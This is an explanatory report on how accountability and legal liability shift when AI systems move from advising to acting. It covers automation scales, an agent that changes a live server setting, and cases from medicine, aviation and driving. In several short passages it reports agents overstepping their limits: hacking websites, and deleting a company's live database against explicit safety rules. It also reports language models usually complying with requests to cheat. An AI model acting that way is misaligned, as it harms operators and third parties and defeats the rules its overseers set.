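# How accountability changes when an advisory AI is allowed to act

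## What it means for an AI system to move from advising to acting

An advisory AI system makes a recommendation that takes effect only if a person carries it out, while an acting system carries out its own choice, with or without a person watching. Often the same software can do both. A program that examines photographs of the eye can point out suspicious spots to a doctor, or it can decide without a doctor whether the patient should see a specialist. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can propose a change to a company's code or make the change itself. People usually call a language model an agent when it acts through tools such as a command line, a web browser or a payment service.

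When an AI system moves from advising to acting, it becomes less clear who is accountable, meaning who must explain an outcome and bear its consequences. If a person carries out every recommendation, that person is the obvious one to answer for mistakes. Once the software acts, at least three parties could be accountable: the developer that built it, the deployer (the organisation that put it into use and decided what it could access), and the user who gave it the task or was responsible for supervising it. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in government, where researchers ask whether the official who relied on a system, the agency that deployed it or the vendor that built it should answer for its output, and whether existing procedures can still identify a responsible party.

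### Four stages and ten levels

Engineers were dividing work between people and machines long before language models existed. Much later work builds on the account by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. They split a task into four stages, any of which a machine can take over:

1. Gathering information. A camera photographs the retina, or a radar unit measures the distance to the car ahead.
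2. Analysing it. Software turns the raw data into an estimate or a forecast, such as the likelihood of disease or the time left before a collision.
3. Selecting an action. The choice falls on one of the possible responses: refer the patient, or brake.
4. Carrying it out. The referral goes to the specialist, or the brakes engage.

A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A hospital scanner may run the first two with very little human help and leave the other two entirely to a doctor. Parasuraman and colleagues also warned that automation changes what people do and can create new coordination work. An engineer whose software now writes the repairs has to check them, and may be worse at checking repairs than at writing them.

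Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for operating undersea machines by remote control, according to the history in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). At level 1 the person does everything unaided. At levels 2 to 4 the computer offers a full set of options, then a shortlist, then a single recommendation, but a person still has to act on it. At level 5 the computer carries out its recommendation if a person approves. At level 6 it goes ahead unless a person vetoes it within a set time, and at level 7 it acts and then has to report. It reports only on request at level 8 and at its own discretion at level 9, and at level 10 it acts without regard to the person.

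On this scale, "advisory" covers levels 2 to 4 and "acting" covers level 5 and above, though systems vary a good deal within each group. Hasan, Kulonen and colleagues (2026), in *An Autonomy-Aware Metamodel for Human-AI Collaboration in Software Engineering*, put the boundary in the same place. Their "suggestive assistant" sits at levels 2 to 4, and a person must confirm any operational use of its output. Their "delegated executor" sits at levels 5 and 6 and may carry out assigned tasks within fixed bounds. In their model, the level also depends on the task and setting, so one agent might run routine tests without being asked but still need a person for anything that touches customer records.

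Accountability is awkward at the levels just above the line between advising and acting. At level 5 the system shows an approval prompt, a request that a person allow one specific action, and acts only after the person approves. The person still decides but no longer does the work, and people often notice problems while doing the work. At levels 6 and 7 the system acts under supervision. The person's silence counts as consent, so the person has to spot the problem and step in.

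Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, grade agents by the role left to the user. From least to most agent autonomy, the user is an operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An operator runs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or reaches a step that needs a sign-off, and an observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues argue that developers choose the level and that an agent's capability doesn't automatically determine it. They support this with a thought experiment that holds the model, its tools and the user's request constant and sketches how the agent would behave at each level. The experiment is fairly convincing, and it matters here because if autonomy is a setting, someone chose it. They also concede that a difference in level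 can mean little in practice, since an agent that needs one quick approval before it starts earning money is about as risky as one that needs none.

### Four fields that have made the move

Medicine, finance, driving and software development each have an advisory form and an acting form of roughly the same technology.

| Field | Advisory form | Acting form | When the acting form arrived |
|---|---|---|---|
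| Medicine | Software that marks suspicious areas on a scan for a doctor (1998) | Eye screening that refers patients without a doctor reading the image | 2018 |
| Trading | A signal that tells a trader to buy or sell | A program that sends the order to the exchange | From the 1980s; about half of US share trading by 2010 |
| Driving | A warning that the car is drifting out of its lane (early 2000s) | A car that steers itself | 2015 with a driver supervising; 2020 for public rides with no driver |
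| Software | Code completion as the programmer types (2021) | An agent that can change a project's code directly | From 2024 |

Trading software was the first to move from advising to acting, and it has gone furthest. The fastest programs send orders in well under a thousandth of a second, too fast for a person to approve each one. Driving took an intermediate step that trading mostly skipped. For years, cars have steered themselves while a driver was required to watch the road, and the car industry has its own scale for the intermediate stages.

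The medical row has the best-documented change. *Expanding Horizons* recounts that in 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first detection software for screening mammograms, the ImageChecker M1000. The software was only advisory. The FDA requires users of such software to read the image before they see the computer's marks, according to *The Current State of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging and Nuclear Medicine*, so the marks serve as a second opinion.

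Twenty years later the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness, without needing a clinician to interpret them. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial that enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites, where existing staff took the photographs after brief training. An independent reading centre graded the same eyes. Among the 819 patients with usable results, the software correctly identified 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and 556 of the 621 who did not.

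That leaves 25 people whom the software missed. With an advisory system, a doctor would also have looked at those photographs and might have caught some of the cases, though not necessarily many. Earlier studies that Abràmoff and colleagues cite found that eye specialists detected between 33% and 73% of cases against the same standard. Without that doctor, an eye specialist can still correct a needless referral, but a patient who is wrongly given the all-clear goes home. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* qualifies the word "autonomous" by noting that, although no physician reviews the image at the point of care, the software only picks out patients for referral and does not give a final diagnosis.

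Some products move from advising to acting in planned steps. In January 2026 Utah began a trial in which an AI chatbot, Doctronic, renews prescriptions. Perrone (2026), in *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, reported in July that human doctors were reviewing every order in the first phase and that the company expected to switch to fully automated refills soon. On the ten-level scale, that switch would move the same chatbot, serving the same patients, from level 5 to level 7 or higher.

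In software, the intermediate step is the pull request, a proposed change to shared code that a colleague reads and accepts before it takes effect. An agent that submits pull requests does all the work on a change but cannot put it in place alone. An agent with commit rights can change the project's code directly, without that review. Feng and colleagues put code completion at the lowest of their five levels and Devin, a coding agent that Cognition announced in 2024, at the second highest.

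### One server fault, handled both ways

Suppose a company runs an online shop, and customers get error messages on busy evenings. A language model reads the logs and server settings and identifies a suspected fault in the limit on connections to the customer database. The shop's software may open at most 100, and the model concludes that the limit should be 400. That is too high, because the database can handle only 300. If the shop's software tries to open more, the payment page, which uses the same database, will stop working.

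The production system is the live one that customers use. The staging system is a copy used for testing, where a bad change hurts nobody outside the company.

In the advisory version, the model recommends a new value for a setting, and the engineer on duty puts it into a pull request. A colleague approves the request, and the engineer applies the change. In the acting version, the model changes the setting on the production system itself at two in the morning and files a report.

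| | The model advises | The model acts |
|---|---|---|
| Who selects the fix? | The model proposes it; the engineer chooses whether to adopt it | The model |
| Who authorises it? | The engineer, and the colleague who accepts the pull request | Nobody for this change; the company did so in general terms when it set the agent up |
| Who executes it? | The engineer | The model |
| Who notices the error? | Probably the engineer, who has just made the change and is watching | An automatic alarm, a customer, or whoever reads the report in the morning |
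| Who undoes it? | The engineer, who knows the old setting | The model, if it detects the fault and can still reach the setting; otherwise an engineer who must first find out what changed |

Execution is the most visible difference, but the authorisation row has changed more. In the acting version, approval is still given, but earlier and in more general terms, and probably by a different person, perhaps a manager who has never heard of the connection limit.

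Microsoft sells an agent of this type, Azure SRE Agent, which looks after programs that run on the company's cloud computers. It can run any command that an administrator could type into the Azure command line, if it has permission. A permission is a technical right to do something, such as restart a server or delete a database. Microsoft keeps permission separate from approval, and the agent must meet both conditions before it acts. In an earlier version's read-only mode, the agent inspected and advised. In review mode, it proposes an action, such as restarting a slow program, which would cause 30 to 60 seconds of downtime, and an administrator presses a button to approve or deny it. In autonomous mode, it restarts the program and then reports the restart.

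It can be hard to tell whether a product advises or acts. In review mode, the agent needs approval only for operations on Azure infrastructure, so it may send emails or post messages without approval. Microsoft recommends review mode for incidents on production systems, yet a new incident response plan defaults to autonomous mode. A customer who keeps that default has a system that acts, perhaps without deliberately choosing one.

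### Liability, error attribution and trust

Liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm or to bear a penalty for it. Say the shop is down for a day and the small traders who sell through it want compensation. Their contracts with the company may settle the matter. If not, they would probably claim negligence, which is liability for failing to take reasonable care. Interface's *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief on agents and the law, explains that courts ask whether a reasonable person could have foreseen the harm, and look to industry standards to judge how much care was due. If the AI only advised, the argument is about the engineer, who could have looked up the database's limit. If the AI acted while the engineer was asleep, the argument shifts to the company's earlier decision to let the agent alter production without approval, and to the developer's testing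 before release. The traders normally have to prove the lack of care, which is hard if nobody can say why the model chose 400.

Under strict liability, a person can be liable without having been careless. In Interface's example, a dog owner who took every precaution may still have to pay when the dog bites. The law mostly keeps this rule for abnormally dangerous activities, and changing a server setting would not usually count as one.

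Error attribution means finding which person, organisation or component caused an error, and assigning blame for it. If a model causes an outage by producing a wrong number, the logs it read may have left out the database's limit, or an administrator may have given it access to production when staging would have been enough. A pull request records who proposed a change and who accepted it. An agent's log can show what the agent did and when, without showing that any person considered the change. Even when the model is the cause, someone else may have to take the blame, because a model cannot pay for the damage.

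Trust here means how far people rely on a system. Calibrated trust is reliance that matches how reliable the system is at the task. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. An engineer who has seen forty good suggestions about restarting programs may approve the forty-first without checking it, even though it concerns database connections, where the model is much weaker. When a system can act, people also express trust through its settings. Microsoft advises customers to watch the agent's proposals for two to four weeks and then switch the kinds they consistently approve to autonomous mode. That is sensible if customers checked the proposals, but approvals given out of habit are very weak evidence that the agent is reliable.

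### Four views and four questions

There are four main views on who should answer for something like the bad server setting. One is that the user or the deploying organisation answers for every action, as with any other tool. Another is that liability should pass to the company that makes or operates the system, because the user no longer controls what an acting system does. A third is that a person must make each consequential decision. The fourth is that limits set in advance, such as which servers an agent can reach and how much it may alter, should replace human approval of each action.

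Which of these is most convincing depends a good deal on four questions of fact:

- Can a human approver or supervisor actually stop a wrong action?
- Whom do observers and jurors blame when a system goes from advising to acting?
- Does users' trust in a system match what it can safely do?
- When no one approved an action, can anyone trace the error to a responsible party?

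## The view that the user or deploying organisation answers for every action

On this view, the company that runs the online shop answers for the outage, even though its engineer was asleep when the model changed the connection limit to 400. The model chose that number, but it could do so only because somebody at the company had picked the agent, connected it to the production system and let it change settings without approval.

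People who hold this view argue that an AI system's actions can always be traced to a person or an organisation, because someone has to supply the account, password and budget that software needs before it can place an order or delete a file. They also argue that if "the AI did it" worked as an excuse, a company could reduce its responsibility by giving its software more freedom, and would have a reason to stop supervising it. The second argument is strong. The first shows only that someone can be identified, not whether that person could have prevented the harm.

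### Rules that already name someone

Aviation has long had a rule of this kind. Section 91.3 of the US Federal Aviation Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft, and the final authority over it. The international rules of the air, in Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, make the pilot in command responsible "whether manipulating the controls or not", which includes when a co-pilot or the autopilot is flying. But this responsibility comes with years of training and the power to break almost any flight rule in an emergency, as far as the emergency requires. Few people who supervise a coding agent have comparable training or authority.

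The Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* currently requires anyone who submits AI-generated code to review all of it and take full responsibility for it. Each proposed change carries a "Signed-off-by" line, with which a contributor certifies the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code under the project's licence. AI agents must not add that line, because only humans can legally make the certification. A contributor who cannot understand and defend a change should not submit it.

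The rule came from a meeting of the kernel's maintainers in late 2025, where, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), human accountability for every change was non-negotiable. At first contributors also had to disclose AI help with an "Assisted-by" tag. In October 2026 Sasha Levin, the developer who had pushed for a written policy, proposed dropping the tag. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026) reported that about 10% of the 18,533 changes in the upcoming version carried it, although developers believed that AI use was much wider. Some contributors had never heard of the requirement and others ignored it on purpose. The current documentation no longer contains the tag, but the person who signs and submits a change has the same duty as before.

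That works partly because the kernel project's rules do not let the AI take the last step. An assistant that finds a bug may write and test a fix, but it must leave the result to a person and never send anything itself, so in this report's terms it is still an advisory system when the code reaches the project. The contributor's legal responsibility is also limited, because the kernel's licence disclaims any warranty. Someone who signs for a bad change risks their reputation and a lot of repair work, but would not normally have to compensate a company whose servers crashed.

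The Competition and Markets Authority, the UK's consumer regulator, tells businesses in *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) that they are responsible for an AI agent's conduct in the same way as for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplied the agent. If a shop's agent wrongly refuses refunds, the shop cannot send the customer to the software vendor. It has broken the law and can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

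### California's AB 316

Under AB 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law's definition of AI covers systems that advise as well as systems that act, and the bill's sponsor mostly had chatbots in mind. *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025) gave as examples cases in which AI had coaxed children into self-harm or suicide.

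The bill met almost no resistance, and LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records a final Assembly vote of 78 to 0. One reason may be that it leaves much of the existing law in place, including California's negligence law. Amendments in September 2025 clarified which defences and evidence remain, and the final text still allows a defendant to argue about causation, foreseeability and comparative fault, meaning how much of the blame belongs to others.

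If the shop were in California, the company could not defend itself by saying that the model chose the number without being asked. It could still argue that nobody could reasonably have foreseen such a choice, or that the developer should have caught the weakness in testing. The foreseeability argument is close to the banned one, because "the AI did it on its own" and "we had no way of knowing that the AI would do it" describe the same events, and a good lawyer will use the second. A law firm's commentary, Mondaq's *California Eliminates the Autonomous AI Defense*, calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted", which seems about right.

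AB 316 also does not settle whether the user or the developer must answer for harm, since it denies both the same excuse. It supports only the claim that some person or company must. The statute has been in force only since January 2026, and judges will have to work out the line between the defence it bans and those it permits. In June 2026, PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) still described liability for agents' harm to consumers as wide open.

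### The FTC chairman's hammer

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law. At a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, an interviewer asked him about an OpenAI agent that had hacked an Australian government health website. He said he would keep resisting the "anthropomorphizing" of these tools for as long as he was chairman. He said AI companies had announced that agents broke loose, but audit trails later showed that someone had instructed them. Townhall's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) quotes his comparison: "The man who wielded the hammer ought to suffer the consequences of his conduct."

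But an agent, unlike a hammer, chooses its own intermediate steps. Ferguson's factual claim is probably true of some incidents and too simple for others. In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small software company. The agent had broken explicit safety rules, as *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) points out, but it stayed within the access its credentials gave it. Brinsa's version of the argument is better because people grant power to an agent through permissions as well as instructions, and they can be responsible for the permissions even when the agent ignored the instructions.

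It is less clear whom Ferguson would hold responsible. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing service with a tool that could generate fake consumer reviews. He objected to punishing the provider of a general tool because some customers might misuse it, and the FTC set the order aside in December 2025. Brinsa takes the dissent and the Austin remarks together to mean that liability should follow direction, knowledge and control, which would usually make the user liable. In the incidents of summer 2026, however, the developer was also the user. OpenAI had built and deployed the badly contained agents that hacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models, and had set them to work. Holding OpenAI responsible fits the tool theory, but gives little guidance for cases where the developer, deployer and user are different parties.

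The remarks have no legal force of their own, and Brinsa notes that no rule or court decision supports them. But in early October, Zweifel-Keegan wrote in *A view from DC* that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI evaluation group METR, reportedly in part over their safety controls for agents. He expects companies to need logs of who authorised a task, what permissions they granted and what limits they enforced.

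### How people cheat through a machine

The tool theory has some experimental support. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied what people ask a machine to do when cheating earns them money. They ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants, and their main test was a simple game in which a participant sees the roll of a die and reports the number. Higher reports earn more money, so a participant who rolls a two can gain by lying and reporting a six.

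Some participants made the reports themselves. Others had to leave the reporting to a machine, and the researchers varied how they could instruct it:

| How the participant instructed the machine | Share who were honest |
|---|---|
| No machine; the participant reported the rolls | About 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number, such as "if the die shows 2, report 2" | About 75% |
| Chose example data for the machine to learn from | Roughly half |
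| Set a goal on a scale from "maximise accuracy" to "maximise profit" | 12–16% |

Participants who gave the machine rules had to spell out the lie to cheat, while those who gave it a goal only had to move a dial towards profit and let the machine work out how to get there. Most of those who set a goal did so. They hadn't told the machine to lie, and could perhaps tell themselves that they hadn't lied either, but they had a fair idea that the profit would come from lying.

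If users were responsible only for misconduct they explicitly ordered, they could easily avoid responsibility by leaving the order unstated. A sales manager could tell an agent to maximise renewals without saying that it should make cancelling difficult. The law would need to hold the manager responsible for what the goal predictably led to.

In further experiments, participants wrote instructions in ordinary language, either to another person or to a language model. They did not consistently ask models to cheat more often than they asked people. Most people who received such requests refused to cheat fully, even when obeying paid better, while the models usually complied. Warnings reduced the models' cheating, and an explicit ban in the user's own request worked best, though it usually did not eliminate it. The models dated from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may refuse more often. Even so,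 an employee given a dishonest instruction might refuse, and a boss who gives the instruction to software instead can lose that check.

The experiments are limited as evidence about responsibility. The stakes were small and the misconduct was deliberate, whereas the shop's engineer only wanted a working website. The same kind of people also behaved very differently depending on the controls they were given, so whoever designs a dial marked "profit" has some part in what users do with it. The results are a good reason to hold users responsible for the goals they set, but they only weakly support holding users alone responsible.

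### When no human agent acted

An employer usually has to pay for wrongs its employees commit in the course of their work, even if it took every care. Lawyers call this vicarious liability, and it looks like a natural model for a company whose AI agent harms someone. The UK regulator draws on it when comparing an AI agent to an employee.

Vicarious liability is hard to apply to software because it passes on a wrong that somebody else has committed. If a delivery driver hits a cyclist, the court asks whether the driver was careless, and if so the employer pays. Software has no legal duty of care to breach, so there is no wrong to pass on. Agency law, the rules under which one party can act for another, has the same gap. An agent in the legal sense agrees to act for the other party and owes it loyalty, which only a legal person can do. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*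 (2006), an influential summary of US law, concludes in a comment that a computer program cannot be an agent.

Employers can also escape liability when an employee was acting for their own purposes rather than the employer's. It is unclear how a court would apply that to software. If an agent told to repair a test server finds a password in an unrelated file and uses it, one can argue either that it was still doing its job or that it had gone far outside it.

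One answer is to treat the program as an instrument instead of comparing it to an employee. The *Restatement* does this, and adds that an unanticipated malfunction has the same consequences for the user as the malfunction of any other instrument. But this would not make the user answer for every action, because the owner of an ordinary tool normally pays for an accident only after being careless. A company that chose a well-tested agent, kept its permissions tight, watched it closely and was unlucky might owe nothing. The comparison with a tool therefore leaves some victims unpaid, although it fits the law well. Treating the agent as an employee would compensate them, but that comparison fits the law badly.

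Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, propose a position between the two. They would judge the software's conduct by an objective standard, roughly that of a reasonable person doing the same task, and hold the people and companies behind it to that standard. A court would not have to find that the program had intentions, but it would have to decide what counts as reasonable conduct for software that can read ten thousand lines of logs in a minute and then miss a fact any junior engineer would know.

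Where a statute places a duty directly on a business, the problem mostly disappears. A shop that must give accurate information to customers has failed to do so whether an employee, a website or an AI agent gave the wrong answer. A tribunal reached a similar result under ordinary negligence law in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim in British Columbia. The airline's chatbot had wrongly told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. Air Canada suggested, in the tribunal's words, that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity". The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. The chatbot only gave advice, so the case doesn't settle anything for systems that act, but it shows that a tribunal may readily reject this argument.

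Crimes are harder to fit into this view, because many require intent. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a US Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that hacking laws are poorly suited to autonomous agents, according to Zweifel-Keegan. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act applies to a person who intentionally gains access to a computer without permission. If a user asked for a security report and the agent broke into a server to write it, perhaps nobody intended the break-in. Defenders of the view can still demand compensation from the user, but they cannot easily treat the user as a criminal, and many wouldn't want to.

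### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a highly automated system fails, the blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who may have had very limited control over what happened. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which folds up in a crash to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the reputation of the technology and the company behind it.

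If Elish is right, a rule that some person must always answer for a machine's actions can be harmful, because a company could keep an employee beside the machine mainly to have someone to blame. The pilot-in-command rule avoids this only to the extent that pilots can take over, and one of Elish's examples is a flight on which taking over went terribly wrong.

Air France flight 447 was flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris on 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The readings became inconsistent, so the autopilot disconnected. The captain was on a rest break, and two co-pilots suddenly had to fly the Airbus A330 by hand, at night and at high altitude. The pilot at the controls pulled the nose up, the aircraft lost lift, and within about four and a half minutes it had fallen into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The stall warning sounded for much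 of that time, but it cut out when the measured speed became too low to be treated as valid, and came back when the pilot briefly and correctly lowered the nose.

French investigators found that the crew had made inappropriate control inputs and never recognised the stall. They also found that the pilots had not been trained to fly the aircraft manually at high altitude with unreliable speed readings. This partly fits Elish's account, because the pilots lacked practice and information that were not really their responsibility to arrange. But "little real control" is not quite accurate, since the controls worked and a crew that understood the situation could have saved the flight.

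The pilots were dead, and French prosecutors brought Airbus and Air France to trial for involuntary manslaughter. In April 2023 a Paris court acquitted both. It found that each company had been negligent, for example over the slow replacement of the speed sensors, but that there was no certain causal link to the crash. Prosecutors appealed, and a second trial followed in 2025. It is easier to connect a crash with a pilot's last action than with a company's decision about sensors or training made years before. That difference alone can shift blame towards the operator, even if nobody intends it.

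The other test of this view is the death of Elaine Herzberg. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, was supposed to watch the road and brake if necessary, but a television show was streaming on her phone and she looked up too late. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in 2019 that her distraction was the probable cause of the crash, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid it or make it less severe.

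The NTSB also reported that Uber's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but kept changing its classification of her and made no allowance for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Engineers had built in a one-second delay before hard braking to prevent false alarms, and Volvo's own emergency braking was off while the computer drove. Uber had earlier cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and it seldom checked whether the remaining person was paying attention. The NTSB listed the company's poor oversight and inadequate safety culture among the contributing causes.

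Prosecutors announced in March 2019 that they saw no basis for charging Uber with a crime. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Vasquez was at fault. Her main job was to monitor the car, and she had a working brake pedal. But she had to monitor it alone for hours while it nearly always drove itself properly, and people are known to do this badly. She controlled one of the many factors that led to Herzberg's death and Uber controlled most of the others, yet only she was prosecuted. On the question of who was punished, the case supports Elish fairly well.

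### Making the organisation carry the duty

Defenders can reasonably reply that Elish's objection applies to individuals. The view doesn't require a safety driver or a night-shift engineer to answer for the machine, because the duty can rest on the organisation that deployed it. Uber could have kept the second person in the car, left Volvo's braking on, or used the camera already in the cabin to check where drivers were looking, none of which Vasquez could have done. If human approvers often miss wrong actions, an organisation can change the permissions or the staffing, while an approver can only try to be more careful.

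Aviation divides the duty in this way. The pilot in command is responsible for operating the aircraft, but passengers' families do not have to sue the pilot. Under the Montreal Convention of 1999, an airline is strictly liable for deaths on international flights up to a set sum. Above that sum, it must pay unless it can show that it was not negligent or that someone else was solely to blame. Families can therefore be compensated while investigators are still debating the crew's role. The company also paid in the Tempe case, where Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks.

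A company can owe compensation without being punished. Companies can pay compensation quite easily, because they have money and insurance. Punishing them is harder, because prosecutors generally need to prove that the company was at fault, and a large organisation's faults tend to be spread over many people's small, individually defensible decisions. A company that pays promptly may still dismiss the engineer who pressed "approve", and no liability rule prevents that.

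The reply also depends on the deploying organisation being large enough to be in control. Uber built its own driving software and could change any part of it. A car rental firm with ten employees that subscribes to an agent cannot retrain the model or inspect its testing, and may not learn that an update has changed how the agent behaves. The firm should probably answer for the permissions it chooses. But if it must also answer for every flaw in a product it cannot inspect or change, it is in much the same position as the safety driver.

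## The view that liability should pass to the maker or operator

On this view, when software takes over driving, prescribing or server maintenance, most of the liability should move from the person who used to do the work to the company that makes the software or runs it as a service. Liability should depend largely on who can retrain the software. In the car rental case, that is the company that built the agent, not the rental firm.

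The economic case draws on the legal scholar Guido Calabresi, who argued in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) that the law should put the cost of an accident on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Suppose 10,000 companies let the same agent manage their servers, and each year one company in a thousand has an outage because the agent misjudges a connection limit. At $50,000 each, the ten outages cause $500,000 in damage a year. The developer could remove the weakness by spending $200,000 on testing. The customers could also prevent the outages by each paying an engineer $300 a year to check the agent's changes, but that would cost $3 million in total. A customer has little reason to pay $300 to avoid an average loss of $50, and a developer that never has to pay for outages has much less reason to spend the $200,000.

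If the figures were different, the same reasoning would support the opposite conclusion. For example, if every customer could prevent the outage by changing one setting, the customers should bear the cost.

Supporters also argue that it is unfair for a manufacturer to tell people they can stop watching the road and then blame them for not watching it. People buy self-driving cars largely so that they can do something else during the trip.

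### Who is driving at level 3

Lawmakers have taken this idea furthest in driving, where they started with terms that engineers had already defined. SAE International, a standards body for the vehicle industry, published its levels of driving automation in 2014 and has revised them several times since.

| SAE level | What the car does | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings, or brakes briefly in an emergency | Drive |
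| 1 | Steers or controls its speed | Do the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls its speed | Watch the road all the time and correct the car |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions, such as slow motorway traffic | Take over when the car asks |
| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions, and brings itself to a safe stop if something fails | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving anywhere a person could drive | Nothing |

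Level 2 and level 3 can feel identical from the driver's seat, because in both the car steers, accelerates and brakes. At level 2, however, the driver has to watch for hazards such as a lorry stopped in the lane ahead, and so is still driving even with both hands off the wheel. At level 3 the car has to detect the hazards, and the person may watch a film as long as they can respond when the car prompts them to take over. Mercedes-Benz's Drive Pilot, a level 3 system that German regulators approved in 2021, gives the person about ten seconds to do so.

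The manufacturer sets the level when it decides what the system is meant to do, so the level doesn't measure how well the system drives. A very good level 2 system may go for weeks without needing a correction, but its driver is still legally responsible when it does need one.

### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act and California's notices

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 puts this distinction into law, though it does not use SAE's numbers. Its main test is whether a car can travel safely and legally while nobody monitors it. When the government authorises a car as self-driving on this basis, it also names an authorised self-driving entity, usually the manufacturer or software developer, which is responsible for how the car drives.

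The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". While the car drives itself, this person commits no offence if it speeds or runs a red light. They must still make sure the car is insured and any children wear seat belts. If the car meets something it cannot handle, it issues a transition demand, a signal to take over within a set period. The immunity lasts until that period ends, and the car must keep driving safely in the meantime. After that, the person is the driver again, with a driver's liabilities. The car must also be able to cope if nobody responds.

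Compensation is handled separately, under a 2018 Act. The car's insurer pays the victim first and can then recover the money from whoever was responsible, possibly the manufacturer. Interface takes this as a model for AI agents, because the victim does not have to wait while companies argue about whose component failed.

Interface also describes the manufacturer or developer as directly liable for driving offences, which slightly overstates what the 2024 Act does. The government can fine the company, order it to correct the fault or withdraw the car's authorisation, but nobody will prosecute it for careless driving. Criminal charges are mainly for hiding or falsifying safety information. Most of this is untested, since the government has been aiming to have the full scheme in force only in the second half of 2027.

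California has taken a more modest approach to driverless cars. In September 2025 police in San Bruno stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but could not issue a ticket because there was no driver. Since July 2026 a state law has let officers issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The notice itself carries no fine, but the department can restrict or suspend a company's permit to operate.

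A suspended permit can harm a company much more than a fine. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her too, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise was slow to tell regulators about the dragging. The state suspended its permits within weeks of the crash, and about a year later General Motors stopped funding the taxi business. Cruise also paid a $500,000 criminal fine for filing a false report, a small sum for a company that had cost General Motors billions. Unlike in Tempe, there was no safety driver to prosecute, and the consequences fell on the company.

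### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot is a level 2 system, so he was supposed to be watching the road. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. The road ended at a junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car went straight through at about 60 miles an hour and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, was standing beside it with her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly hurt.

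Angulo and Benavides's family settled with McGee and also sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. They argued that Tesla had designed Autopilot for motorways but let drivers switch it on almost anywhere, that the car did too little to check whether the driver was paying attention, and that Tesla's publicity had made people trust the system too much. Tesla answered that McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control, and that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash.

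On 1 August 2025 the jury found that Tesla had sold the car with a defective design and inadequate warnings. It assigned 67% of the fault to McGee and 33% to Tesla, and put the victims' losses at $129 million. Because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own share of the fault, Tesla owed about $42.6 million of that. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant, bringing Tesla's total to about $243 million.

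In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. Tesla had said immediately after the verdict that it would appeal, and the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit can reduce the award or throw it out.

The verdict shows that a manufacturer can be held partly liable for a system below level 3, while the driver is still legally supervising. The jury found the driver mostly to blame, but it also held Tesla responsible for something he could not have changed, a design that allowed Autopilot to run on a road it was not built for.

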